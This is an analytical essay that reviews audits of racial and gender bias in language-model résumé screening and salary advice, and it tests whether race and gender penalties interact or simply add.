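The contrasts for Eastern European and Black American applicants were −1.05 and −0.95. Their p-values were 0.026 and 0.041 before the correction, but 0.41 and 0.66 after it. The other five contrasts were not significant even before the correction, and the one for Arab applicants was slightly positive.

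The coefficients can also be used to compare the two American groups, which bears more directly on the question about Black women. All scores below are in points relative to Dutch men.

| Comparison | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Turkish | 0 | +0.61 | −0.86 | −2.03 | −1.78 |
| White and Black American | −1.13 | −0.17 | −1.37 | −1.71 | −1.30 |

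The penalty for Turkish women exceeded the sum of the separate effects, which predict a score of −0.25. Turkish women scored −2.03. (The article's text gives 1.78 points as the gap between Turkish women and Turkish men, but its coefficients put that gap at 1.17.) Lippens describes the result as consistent with the women's double minority status. Yet Dutch women scored slightly higher than Dutch men, so there was no general penalty for women to add to the ethnic one. A penalty specific to Turkish women is closer to King's idea than to Beal's.

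The American comparison also supports the view. Black women scored 1.54 points below White women, while Black men scored only 0.24 below White men, and Black women had the lowest score of the four groups. Lippens did not test the 1.30-point difference between these gaps. If its standard error is about 0.47, like those of the other interaction terms, the difference would be 2.8 standard errors from zero and better support for the view than the −0.95, which uses Dutch applicants as the baseline.

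The standard errors allow for repeated vacancies but not for repeated names, so if individual names matter, the contrasts are less certain than their p-values suggest. Lippens found much larger differences between names within a group than between groups, including a 7-point gap between two Central African men. Some of this must be chance. The audit used 812 full names, or about 45 per group, which makes nearly a thousand possible pairs in each group, so a few large gaps would appear even if names had no effect. It is also unclear how GPT-3.5 treated American names on the CVs of Belgians applying for jobs in Flanders.

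GPT-3.5 gave 42% of applicants exactly 70 and another 25% exactly 50, so a contrast of one or two points out of 100 could come from a few applicants losing 20 points each. If the Turkish contrast consisted entirely of 70s that became 50s, it would represent about nine extra downgrades per 100 Turkish women, and an employer with a cut-off of 60 would reject all nine. Lippens examined cut-offs only for ethnicity. At 60, the employer would invite 74.9% of Dutch applicants and 69.2% of the others.

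### The salary offers in What's in a Name?

In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) concluded more broadly that names associated with Black women receive the least advantageous outcomes. They combined 42 prompt templates asking for advice about a named person with 40 names and ran each combination 100 times on GPT-4, producing 168,000 responses. Every answer was a number, such as the price to offer someone for a used bicycle, a candidate's chance of winning an election, or a starting salary. Each request had one version with no details, one with a description, and one with both a description and a relevant figure, such as the applicant's previous salary. They paired Black first names with the surname Washington and White ones with Becker, so both parts of the name signaled race.

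When the researchers averaged the results over every scenario except sports, Black women's names did worst by a wide margin. They caution that this analysis "does not equate to an evaluation of intersectionality", because a group can come last without its disadvantage exceeding the sum of the race and gender disadvantages. In the bicycle prompt without details, for example, GPT-4 suggested offering $226 to White men, $86 to Black men, $81 to White women and $61 to Black women. The race gap was $140 among men but $20 among women, so the contrast is +$120, meaning that Black women's disadvantage was $120 less than the sum.

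The results from the salary prompts fit the view better. The prompts covered three jobs in three versions each, and GPT-4's group averages give a negative contrast in all nine cases. Five of the nine contrasts are distinguishable from zero if every response is treated as independent, but that assumption is generous because each group had only ten names.

However, Black women received the lowest offer in only four of the nine, and GPT-4 offered Black men more than White men in eight. For a software developer without further details, it offered Black men $1,480 more than White men and Black women $1,200 more than White women. The contrast is −$280, even though neither Black group was offered less than its White counterpart. The lawyer prompt without details shows a clearer penalty, since GPT-4 offered Black men $1,465 more than White men but Black women $410 less than White women. Stating the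 applicant's previous salary reduced the contrast to between −$36 and −$221.

Salinas and colleagues ran the same prompts on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large. The contrasts below are in dollars and come from the prompt versions without details.

| Job | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | −821 | −283 | −351 | +265 |
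| Software developer | −280 | +990 | −441 | −1,430 |
| Lawyer | −1,875 | −1,232 | −1,317 | +4,295 |

Most of the contrasts are negative, and for three of the four models the largest negative contrast is on the lawyer prompt, as a stereotype about professional jobs would predict. For the fourth, Mistral Large, the lawyer contrast is positive. It offered Black women $90,190, the lowest of the four groups, but the race gap was smaller among women ($2,355) than among men ($6,650).

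All these models are now obsolete, so the two audits are evidence about how models behaved in 2023 and 2024. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, cites a later test with over 750,000 hiring and salary prompts in which models favored White women's names. That ranking isn't enough to determine whether the contrast is positive or negative.

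### Does it matter whether the effects interact?

Defenders of the view can reply that a Black woman who doesn't get an interview loses the same opportunity whether her disadvantage equals, exceeds or falls short of the sum of the race and gender penalties. The law may not require an interaction between race and gender either, because disparate impact depends on the size of the gap between groups. In American law, disparate impact means that a practice affects groups unequally without a sound justification, and Salinas and colleagues interpret their results as possible evidence of it.

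Additive effects can also produce a large disadvantage that separate checks for race and gender understate. Suppose a program shortlists 50% of White men, 40% of White women, 40% of Black men and 30% of Black women. With equal numbers in each group, the impact ratio is 0.78 for Black applicants and 0.78 for women. The ratio for Black women compared with White men is 0.60, although the contrast is zero.

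This is a good argument for measuring Black women's outcomes separately, and it fits Crenshaw's category of double discrimination. But it supports only the claim that Black women are worst off, not that they bear an extra penalty. The difference matters for choosing a remedy. If the effects of race and gender add, closing the race gap and the gender gap also closes the gap between Black women and White men. If they interact, an employer could equalize the overall rates for race and for gender and still shortlist 50% of White women and 40% of Black women, provided that it shortlisted 40% of White men and 50% of Black men.

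The reply also depends on Black women being worst off, which varies between tests. An and colleagues found that language models scored Black women highest, and in a Bloomberg News test the groups' ranking changed with the job.

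## The view that Black men bear the extra penalty

A screening program can rate Black women favorably and still penalize men for being Black. The interaction contrast is then positive, and if Black men also rank last, it makes sense to say that they bear the extra penalty. The main theory behind this view comes from research on prejudice between groups.

### The subordinate male target hypothesis

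The psychologists Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto set out the subordinate male target hypothesis in *Social Dominance* (1999). It holds that active discrimination against a subordinate group falls mainly on its men. Sidanius and Pratto argued that hierarchies of gender work differently from those of race, class and religion. In their account, conflict between races is mostly conflict between men, and men of the dominant group treat subordinate men as rivals for status and resources. Dominant men may control or exploit subordinate women, but they have less reason to shut them out as competitors. Sidanius and Pratto offered this as an alternative to double jeopardy, under which minority women would face the heaviest discrimination.

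Later experiments tested the role of fear. In 2009 Carlos David Navarrete, working with Sidanius and others, showed White and Black Americans faces and paired some of the faces with mild electric shocks. After the shocks stopped, participants' learned fear of men of the other race persisted, while their fear of women of the other race faded. This supports the idea that people perceive threat mainly in the other group's men, though a physical reaction to a face is very different from a decision about a résumé.

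In the United States, stereotypes portray Black men as violent or criminal. A recruiter who has absorbed them might worry more about theft, safety or customers' reactions when considering a Black man than when considering a Black woman.

The hypothesis therefore predicts a positive contrast, because being Black should lower men's ratings more than women's. Black women could still rank last if the employer also rated all women well below men, as in King's income figures.

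A positive contrast can have causes other than threat. Intersectional invisibility can produce one, since hostility toward the typical Black person would mostly miss Black women. A program can also produce one by giving Black women a bonus and treating Black men exactly like White men, which leaves Black men with no racial penalty. An audit that supports this view should therefore also find Black men below White men.

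Language models don't feel rivalry or fear, so the hypothesis can apply to them only through the human-written text they are trained on. If text about crime mentions Black men's names more often than Black women's, an embedding model may place a résumé headed Darnell Williams farther from a job description than one headed Latoya Williams, and a chat model may rate it lower. The penalty should then be largest for jobs in which employers worry about safety or theft. Neither of the two main audits behind this view tested that prediction.

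### An and colleagues' audit of GPT-3.5

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, found a racial penalty for men and none for women. They downloaded 1,250 real résumés for each of 20 entry-level jobs and recorded the work histories, education and skills. They then randomly combined these characteristics into about 361,000 fictitious résumés for applicants in five states. Each résumé had a name that signaled one of the four groups, which were equal in size. GPT-3.5 scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for a particular job.

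Each of the four groups had different résumés, whereas a paired design would give them the same ones, so differences in quality cancel out only on average. With about 90,000 résumés per group, they should cancel out well. The regression also adjusts for experience, education, job, state and last job title. The results below are relative to White men.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast |
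|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, in points | 0 | +0.223 | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.459 |
| Chance of scoring 80 or more, in percentage points | 0 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.7 | +1.7 |

Among women, Black applicants scored 0.379 − 0.223 = 0.156 points above White applicants. Among men, Black applicants scored 0.303 points below White applicants. The contrast is therefore 0.156 − (−0.303) = +0.459.

An audit of race alone would have largely missed this. The race gaps of +0.156 among women and −0.303 among men average about −0.07, and the regression that combines men and women gives −0.074, which is significant only at the 10% level. If *g* is the average race gap and *c* is the contrast, the gap is *g* + *c*/2 among women and *g* − *c*/2 among men. Here *c*/2 is 0.23, about three times the size of *g*, so being Black raises women's scores and lowers men's.

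An and colleagues compared each group with White men and found p-values below 0.001 in all three cases, but they did not test the contrast. Their figures allow a rough test. A gap of 0.074 that is significant at the 10% level but not the 5% level has a standard error of about 0.04. With four equal groups, the standard error of the contrast is about twice that, so the contrast of +0.459 is more than five standard errors from zero. The true uncertainty is larger if individual names affect scores, because the standard errors are not adjusted for repeated names.

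The gaps are small on a 100-point scale. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points would result if about six in every hundred Black men scored five points lower than they otherwise would.

At a cut-off of 80, about 35% of all applicants would advance. The gaps in the table imply rates of roughly 34.6% for White men, 36.0% for White women, 33.2% for Black men and 36.3% for Black women. Black men's rate is 91% of Black women's, but an employer who monitored only race would see almost no disparity, because the rate for all Black applicants is 98% of the rate for all White applicants.

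These results fit the subordinate male target hypothesis in that Black men have the lowest scores and the racial penalty falls only on men. But the hypothesis predicts a smaller penalty for Black women than for Black men, so it does not explain why GPT-3.5 scored Black women above White women. That advantage accounts for about a third of the contrast (0.156 of 0.459), and the penalty for Black men accounts for the rest.

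An and colleagues checked whether the result depended on how they set up the study. Black men scored lower in jobs with either a high or a low share of Black workers, and the pattern also held when the prompt included a full job posting, with or without an equal opportunity statement. The penalty for Black men seemed larger for applicants from Florida, Georgia and Texas than for those from California and New York. The researchers connect this difference with the states' politics but treat the link as only suggestive, since five states are too few to separate politics from other differences. They also repeated the analysis on 500 random subsamples, each a fifth of the data, and the gaps kept the same signs. This rules out a few odd résumés as the cause, but not a quirk of the model, since all 500 subsamples share it.

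Other audits of GPT-3.5 got different results from An and colleagues' audit. Lippens found the lowest scores for Black women, with a contrast of −1.30 between the two American groups. An and colleagues used about ten times as many résumés and an American setting, so their audit is better evidence about American hiring. But the two audits also differ in language, prompt and range of jobs, and any of these could have reversed the sign. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which tested fourteen models with pairs of résumés, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men by 1.92 percentage points, whereas An and colleagues found that it favored women.

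### The other four models

An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B in the version they published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. They report differences in hiring probability of about 1 to 3 percentage points at a certain cut-off.

All five models gave women higher scores, but the results for Black men are less uniform. The abstract describes "many models" as biased against them. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, says in one place that "most models" penalized Black men and in another that all five did. "Most" fits the abstract better and would mean that at least one model did not clearly score Black men below White men. Such a model could still have a positive contrast if it scored Black women above White women, but this would reflect a bonus for Black women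 rather than a penalty for Black men.

The same summary estimates that if employers across the United States used such tools only for entry-level jobs, GPT-3.5's gaps at a cut-off of 80 could affect about 190,000 Black women, 820,000 White women and 150,000 Black men. This estimate extends results from one model and one cut-off to the whole country, so it is best read as an illustration. An and colleagues warn that results for entry-level jobs may not apply to skilled or managerial ones.

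In Salinas and colleagues' salary prompts, GPT-4 offered Black men more than White men in eight of nine cases, which is hard to reconcile with a general association between Black men and threat.

### Wilson and Caliskan's pairwise results

Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit found the most one-sided result against Black men. It tested three embedding models (E5-Mistral-7b-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral) on nine occupations, for a total of 27 combinations. For each combination, they took résumés with names associated with two groups, shortlisted the top 10% for every job description and used a chi-square test to check whether one group had significantly more places than the other. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tests.

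| Groups compared | First group favored | Second group favored | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and White women | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| All men and all women | 14 | 3 | 10 |

The models favored White men over Black men in every test, but the results for women were mixed. GritLM favored White women over Black women in all nine occupations, while the other two models together favored White women in only four tests and Black women in seven. In those two models, being Black consistently counted against men but had no consistent effect on women, which is close to what the subordinate male target hypothesis predicts.

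But these figures count significant tests and do not measure the size of any gap. A significant gap of half a point counts the same as one of ten points. Wilson and Caliskan blur this distinction in their 2025 summary when they write that the models selected Black men's names 0% of the time when compared with White men's. The 0% means that Black men came out significantly ahead in none of the tests, not that no Black man reached a shortlist.

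The contrast requires the four selection rates, preferably from a single shortlist. Wilson and Caliskan drew a separate shortlist for each pair of groups, so the score needed to reach the top 10% could differ between the men's comparison and the women's. They also omitted two pairings, White men with Black women and White women with Black men, because those groups differ in both race and gender. The contrast can be calculated without these pairings, but they are needed to rank all four groups. The results show that Black men usually trail both White men and Black women, but not whether Black women trail White men.

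The 27 tests are also not fully independent, because all three models derive from Mistral 7B and every test of a given pair uses the same forty first names. Three of the twenty names for Black men, Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, also suggest a Muslim background, so part of the penalty could reflect religion. The women's list has a similar problem, since Aisha also suggests a Muslim background and Asha, Nisha and Chandra are common South Asian names.

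Results for the underlying similarity scores are less uniform. White men's résumés were significantly closer to the job descriptions than Black men's in four occupations: miscellaneous managers, marketing and sales managers, accountants and auditors, and designers. Black women's résumés were significantly closer than Black men's in six. The two kinds of test may differ in sensitivity, but the "all 27 tests" result applies to the top tenth of the ranking, not to average scores.

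### The three hypotheses from Ghavami and Peplau

Wilson and Caliskan write that their results validate three hypotheses from Ghavami and Peplau (2013), *An intersectional analysis of gender and ethnic stereotypes*. In that study, 627 American undergraduates each listed ten attributes that people associate with one group, such as Black people, women or Black women. Ghavami and Peplau then compared the lists. They drew their hypotheses from intersectionality and from Sidanius and Pratto's theory:

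1. Stereotypes of a combined group, such as Black women, contain elements that do not come from adding the stereotypes of its race and its gender.
2. Stereotypes of an ethnic group resemble those of its men more than those of its women.
3. Stereotypes of men and of women resemble those of White men and White women most closely, and those of Black men and Black women least.

The students' lists supported the first two hypotheses. They supported the third for women, but the results for men were mixed.

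Wilson and Caliskan's version of the first hypothesis is that the sum of the race and gender biases does not explain the combined biases. Their counts suggest this, because the race result is much more one-sided among men. But they have not ruled out additive effects, because they did not test whether the race gap differs between men and women. A constant race penalty could produce a significant gap in every test among men but in fewer tests among women if the women's scores varied more or lay farther from the cut-off.

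For the second, they compare the combined race tests, in which the models favored White names 85.1% of the time, with the results for men (100%) and women (48.1%). The combined figure is indeed closer to the men's. However, the paper describes it as coming from 27 tests, and no whole number of tests out of 27 gives the reported 8.6% in favor of Black names. The shares fit 69, 7 and 5 tests out of 81, so the comparison may mix results from several cut-offs with results from one.

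When the groups are equal in size and compete for one shortlist, the overall race gap is the average of the gap among men and the gap among women, whatever the model does. Counts of significant tests can look closer to the men's result, because a gap that is already significant in every test cannot raise the count further. So the audit cannot confirm the second hypothesis as Ghavami and Peplau meant it, which concerned the content of stereotypes.

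The third hypothesis fits the results worst. In the combined gender tests, the models favored men 14 times and women 3 times. Among White applicants they favored men 5 times and women 7 times, and among Black applicants they favored men 4 times and women 18 times. The combined result is closer to the one for White applicants because women's lead is smaller there, but women lead in both groups, while men lead in the combined tests.

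### Men ahead overall, women ahead within each race

This last discrepancy affects how far the other figures can be trusted. Black women were significantly ahead of Black men in 18 of the 27 combinations of model and occupation, and White men were significantly ahead of White women in only 5. So in at least 13 combinations, Black women were significantly ahead of Black men and White men had no significant lead over White women. One would expect women to lead overall in most of those 13, but the combined tests found women ahead in only 3 of the 27.

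The separate shortlists could explain some of this. When all four groups compete, White names take most of the places, and the cut-off is lower than when White applicants compete only with each other. White men could lead White women at the lower cut-off but trail them at the higher one. However, this would have to happen in many combinations, and by enough to outweigh Black women's lead over Black men. An error in labeling or counting could also produce these figures.

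The abstract of Wilson and Caliskan's paper, as published in October 2024, still gives 11.1% as the share of tests that favored women's names, and the 2025 summary repeats the overall preference for men without addressing the conflict. A table of selection rates for all four groups, drawn from a single shortlist, would resolve it. Without one, the comparison of White and Black men is the audit's best support for this view, since the combined race result is in the same direction.

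### Name frequency

In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in text as the Black men's names. Wilson and Caliskan chose this ratio because 75.5% of Americans identify as White alone and 13.6% as Black alone. They measured how common each name was in Dolma, a public collection of text, as a stand-in for Mistral's unreleased training data.

They then repeated the race tests with White names that were about as common as the Black men's names, including Brittany, Danielle, Spencer and Ricky. This reversed the result, with the models favoring Black names in 14 of 27 tests and White names in 6, and showing no significant difference in the other 7. Wilson and Caliskan read this as an example of the models' sensitivity to "low level features", but they kept the population-based names for their main results because recruiters would see a similar mix.

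If Black applicants tend to have rarer names, a model that favors common names harms them whatever the reason, and the first set of names captures that harm. The second set is better for isolating the effect of the racial signal. The reversal there makes a general bias against Black names a less likely explanation. If such bias were the main cause, equally common White names should still have come out ahead, though perhaps by less.

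However, Wilson and Caliskan report the reversal only for men and women combined. It could come entirely from Black women's names while Black men still trailed White men, which would be consistent with the subordinate male target hypothesis. No one has published a check of whether the penalty for Black men, the central result for this view, holds when the names are equally common.

The lists of names in the paper's appendix do give some indirect evidence. The aim was for Black women's names to be about as common as Black men's, but they were considerably rarer:

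| Names in the main experiment | Median appearances in Dolma |
|---|---|
| White men | 10.1 million |
| White women | 10.1 million |
| Black men | 1.8 million |
| Black women | 0.5 million |

The typical White name was therefore about 5.5 times as common as the typical Black name among men, but about 20 times as common among women. If the models simply favored common names, the race gap should have been larger among women, and Black men should have done better than Black women. Both results were the opposite. Name frequency may explain much of the overall preference for White names, but it poorly explains why Black men did worse than Black women.

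These counts are rough because May, Hope and Grant are ordinary words, Kenya is a country and Jackson is a common surname, so many of their appearances in Dolma aren't as first names. Medians reduce the influence of such cases. The frequency of the full name might affect a model more than the frequency of the first name, but full-name counts lead to the same conclusion. Jerome Williams appears 17,153 times and Tyrone Williams 8,664 times, while the most common full name on the Black women's list, Monique Williams, appears 2,550 times.

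### Résumé length

Wilson and Caliskan also tested résumés that contained only a name and a job title. With so little other text, the name should have more influence on the similarity score. They report more bias with these shorter résumés, as the gaps were larger and more tests were significant.

Shortening the résumés also lowered the share of race tests that favored White names from 85.1% to 62.9% and raised the share that favored Black names from 8.6% to 33.3%. The models favored men in 14 of the 27 gender tests at either length, but the number of tests that favored women rose from 3 to 9. The weaker preference for White names suggests that the effect of a name depends partly on the text around it. If the names alone carried a strong negative association for Black applicants, removing the rest of the résumé should have strengthened that preference. Wilson and Caliskan do not give separate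 results for the four groups, so it is unclear whether Black men's position improved.

### What newer tests find

GPT-3.5 and the three Mistral-based embedding models are now obsolete, and tests of later chat models mostly show a different overall pattern. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates. They suspect that the companies' later training against bias is responsible. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, every model released in 2024 or later with complete gender data either favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, or showed no gender gap. Only one of the fourteen models favored White names, and models that favored Black names also tended to favor women's names.

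A model can prefer Black names overall and still penalize Black men. The race gap among men is *g* − *c*/2, so Black men fall below White men whenever the contrast is more than twice the average race gap. If a model favored Black applicants by 1 percentage point on average, a contrast of +3 would put Black women 2.5 points above White women and Black men half a point below White men. A contrast of +1 would put Black men half a point above White men. The separate figures for race and gender could be the same in both cases, and the contrast could be zero even if a model strongly preferred both Black names and women's names.

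## The view that race and gender effects simply add

A screening program can treat Black women differently even if it responds to race and gender separately. One cue on a résumé signals that the applicant is a woman, another signals that the applicant is Black, and each may shift the score by its own fixed amount. The interaction contrast is then zero, meaning that the combined effect equals the sum of the two separate effects. Researchers can test this account of how the program works against data, and it could prove false.

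If race and gender effects simply add, two separate biases can look like a bias specific to one combination of race and gender. Suppose a model adds 3 points to every woman's score and 2 points to every Black applicant's score. Black women then finish 5 points ahead of White men, the widest gap between any two groups. An auditor who compared only those two groups might wrongly report a preference specific to Black women.

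Mild biases can also be expected to roughly add for a mathematical reason. If being a woman raises the chance of selection by 12% and being Black raises it by 8%, adding the two gives 20% and multiplying them gives 21%. Most smooth ways of combining two small effects give nearly the same answer, although a cut-off or coarse rounding can produce a larger difference. A departure from additivity as large as the separate effects therefore needs another cause, such as a stereotype about Black men that does not extend to Black women.

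### Wang, Shen and Thaler's 29 models

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 20 aligned models and nine base models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation they created 100 fictitious candidates, drawing education, grades, work experience and skills from public labor data. A block of text near the top of each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status, which gave eight versions of every candidate. The résumés included no names.

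Each model saw the résumés of two candidates for the same job and chose one. It made 70,800 such choices, for about two million across all models. The researchers ran a logistic regression of the choice on the differences between the two candidates in qualifications and demographics. Because the model has to pick one of the two, the odds of choosing a woman over an otherwise identical man equal the ratio of the rates at which it selects them, and the coefficients are logarithms of these ratios. In aligned models, the coefficient for women is +0.119, so a model would choose the woman about 53 times in 100, or 13% more often than the man.

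| Log ratio | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +0.026 | +0.119 |
| Black compared with White candidates | +0.019 | +0.079 |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled candidates | −0.035 | −0.066 |
| Interaction contrast for race and gender | −0.001 | −0.017 |
| 95% confidence interval for the contrast | −0.019 to +0.017 | −0.040 to +0.007 |

Aligned models selected Black candidates 8% more often than White ones and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Every aligned model favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates. The two race and gender contrasts were not significant, nor were the interactions of gender or race with disability. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effects are additive.

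Ten aligned models were compared with their own base versions to isolate the effect of alignment. Alignment made the advantages for women and for Black candidates about five times as large (increases of 396% and 413%, respectively). It also increased the penalty for disability by 152%.

These percentages partly reflect that alignment made the models more responsive to everything on the résumé. Base models chose almost at random, and the weight on each qualification rose by 235% to 352% after alignment. The advantage for women grew only from the equivalent of about 1.2 years of education to 1.3, and the advantage for Black candidates from about 0.9 years to 1.0. Both advantages grew by more than 40% relative to grades. Alignment therefore raised the influence of race and gender relative to qualifications, but by much less than fivefold.

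The near-random choices also make the base models' contrast of −0.001 weak evidence for additivity. A model that barely distinguishes between candidates will show hardly any interaction, whatever associations it has learned. The aligned models are a better test because they did respond to race and gender.

Race and gender effects that add to each other can still vary with a candidate's skills. In the aligned models, an increase of one standard deviation in general skills added 0.19 to the log odds of choosing a White man without a disability. The same increase added a further 0.13 if the candidate was a woman and 0.12 if the candidate was Black. Race and gender therefore mattered more on strong résumés than on weak ones. The additivity test applies to the average across all these résumés.

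Wang and colleagues also examined the internal state of one model, Olmo-3-32B. They changed a single label in a pair of résumés, for example from White to Black, and measured how far this moved the model's internal state toward choosing that candidate. At the last layer, alignment had shifted this measure by +0.267 for women and +0.440 for Black candidates. The researchers changed only one label at a time, so they did not directly test whether the two shifts add inside the model.

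### How large an interaction the data exclude

For aligned models, the confidence interval for the contrast runs from −0.040 to +0.007. The interval therefore places Black women's selection rate between 4% below and 0.7% above the rate expected from adding the separate effects of race and gender.

The interval is narrow enough to exclude some important patterns. The models favored Black candidates by 0.079 on average, so Black men would fall below White men only if the contrast were above about +0.16, which is far outside the interval. Black women would fall below White women only if the contrast were below roughly −0.16, which the interval also excludes.

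A milder interaction remains possible. The estimated advantage of being Black is 0.093 among men and 0.076 among women, and at the lower end of the interval the advantage among women would be little more than half that among men. The interaction has the sign that the first view predicts, but Black women are the most favored group here, and their lead over White men is slightly smaller than the product of the two separate advantages.

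Effects that add in log ratios multiply in selection rates, so the prediction is a product. Suppose an employer shortlists 30% of White men and the ratios from the aligned models apply. The rates would be 33.9% for White women and 32.4% for Black men. For Black women, multiplying the ratios gives a predicted rate of 30% × 1.13 × 1.08 = 36.6%, and adding the percentage-point gaps gives 33.9% + 32.4% − 30% = 36.3%.

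The two predictions differ by only 0.3 points, so a large interaction would appear on either scale. When calculated with the separate effects from the regression that includes the interaction, the contrast at this base rate is about −0.2 percentage points, with a range of roughly −1.1 to +0.7. That range is narrow enough for an employer who considers differences under 1.5 points negligible to accept additivity, but slightly too wide for one whose limit is 1 point.

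That conclusion applies only to the average of these models. The standard errors allow for differences between occupations but not between models, because Wang and colleagues judged 20 models too few for that correction. A different set of models could have a different average, and an average near zero could result from sizable contrasts in opposite directions.

### Ten model families, one at a time

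*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports results for individual models. The researchers tested ten model families, each in a base and an aligned version, on 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each prompt contained a vacancy and short profiles of two applicants. They gave one applicant eight identities in turn, using names to signal race and gender and graduation year to signal an age of 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They ran each version of the prompt 20 times, reversing the applicants' order in half of the runs. The callback rate is the share of runs in which the model chose the applicant whose identity varied.

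Their main regression includes no interactions, but a version in an appendix does. In that version, the coefficient for Black and female together is the interaction contrast among younger applicants, shown here in percentage points. An asterisk marks significance at the 5% level.

| Model family | Base version | Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | 0 | −4* |
| Falcon H1 | −1 | −2* |
| Gemma 3 | −5* | 0 |
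| GLM 4 | −5* | −2* |
| Granite 4 | −10* | 0 |
| Ministral 3 | +4* | +1 |
| Moonlight | −4* | +2 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | +1 | −2* |
| Olmo 3 | −4* | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0 | +3* |

Eleven of the 20 contrasts are significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so many individual models do not simply add the effects of race and gender. Nine of the eleven are negative, and the largest is in a base model.

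Yet the average for the aligned versions is only −0.4 points. The pooled estimate from Wang and colleagues is also about −0.4 points when converted to a choice between two evenly matched candidates. But the aligned versions in the table vary widely. Their contrasts have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so another ten models could easily have an average that is a point higher or lower. The base versions average −2.4 points, partly because of Granite 4.

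The base version of Granite 4 fits the view that Black women bear an extra penalty. Among younger applicants, it put White women 5 points ahead of White men and Black men 2 points behind White men. If these effects simply added, Black women would be 3 points ahead of White men, but they were 7 points behind. In the base version of Gemma 3, Black women were 6 points behind White men, compared with the 1 point predicted by adding the effects. Alignment removed the extra penalty in both model families.

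The negative contrasts that remain in aligned models reflect a smaller advantage for Black women than the sum predicts, not a penalty. Ernie 4.5 favored White women and Black men over White men by 3 points each. If these effects simply added, Black women would lead White men by 6 points, but they led by 2. Qwen 3.5 had the opposite pattern, with Black women leading by 4 points where the sum predicts 1. In all ten aligned versions, younger Black women did at least 2 points better than younger White men, and younger Black men did no worse than younger White men.

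Age can also change the contrast. In the aligned version of Ernie 4.5, the contrast shrank from −4 points among younger applicants to about −2 among older ones, while in Falcon H1 it grew from −2 to about −4. The change with age was not significant in any other aligned version.

Alignment also had a less consistent effect in Bone and colleagues' study than in Wang and colleagues'. On average, it raised callback rates by 1.5 points for Black applicants and 1.1 points for women. Excluding Gemma 3 and Granite 4 brought the shift for Black applicants close to zero, and excluding Nemotron Nano 3 reduced the shift for women to 0.5 points.

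### Exclusion rates and age

Bone and colleagues focused mainly on applicants whom nearly every model rejects. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models had a callback rate below 50% for that person. The overall exclusion rate was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the aligned models. Most of this increase came from closer agreement about who was qualified, because the aligned models responded more consistently to skills, job titles and degrees.

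Exclusion rates for the aligned versions ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age. Bone and colleagues call these intersectional exclusion rates, but most of the 9.5-point range comes from age alone. Older applicants had an average rate of 20.1% and younger applicants 14.5%, a difference of 5.6 points. That leaves about 4 points for race and gender together.

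A list of eight unequal rates can thus look like a complicated interaction when one strong bias and two weaker ones account for much of the difference between them. Bone and colleagues did not test whether race and gender interact in these exclusion rates. Even if race and gender do interact there, the cause could be the double cut-off of 50% and nine models, which can create interactions from additive callback rates.

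### Job postings and simulated job seekers

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, also found no significant interaction between race and gender, but their test is further from hiring. They studied how the wording of a job posting affects six small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In some experiments, the model acted as a recruiter and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend a job to a candidate. In others, it played a job seeker of a stated race or gender and rated its own interest in the job.

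The wording of job postings strongly affected the simulated recruiters' scores. Women's average score was 7.53 for postings that stressed cooperation and 6.72 for postings with words such as "competitive" and "decisive". Men's average fell from 7.11 to 6.85, which was not a significant change. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also compared postings that welcomed underrepresented groups with postings that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities. Black candidates scored 2.20 points lower under the cultural-fit postings, and White candidates scored 1.00 point lower. But White candidates had scored lowest under the welcoming postings, at 7.16 compared with 8.45 for Black candidates.

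The researchers combined race and gender only for the simulated job seekers. They used four racial groups and two genders, and calculated the difference between female and male scores for each model and posting. They then tested whether this difference varied by race. The variation was not significant for either the welcoming postings (p = 0.62) or the "cultural fit" postings (p = 0.21). For the "cultural fit" postings, Black women's average interest was 6.80 and Black men's was 6.78.

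This result offers little support for additivity in screening, because it concerns job seekers' interest in a vacancy rather than employers' decisions. The choice of role also made an interaction harder to find, because gender had hardly affected the simulated job seekers in the earlier experiments. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that the null result may be due to the postings, for which they chose phrases associated with racial exclusion but not with gender. They give p-values without confidence intervals, so it is unclear how large an interaction their data could rule out.

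### Why An and colleagues found something different

An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored Black men below White men and Black women above White women. At a cut-off of 80, the four selection rates give a contrast of about +0.05 in log ratios. That is above +0.007, the upper end of the interval for aligned models in Wang and colleagues' study, so neither the scale nor a lack of data explains the disagreement. The two studies signaled race and gender differently, tested different models and asked the models for different outputs.

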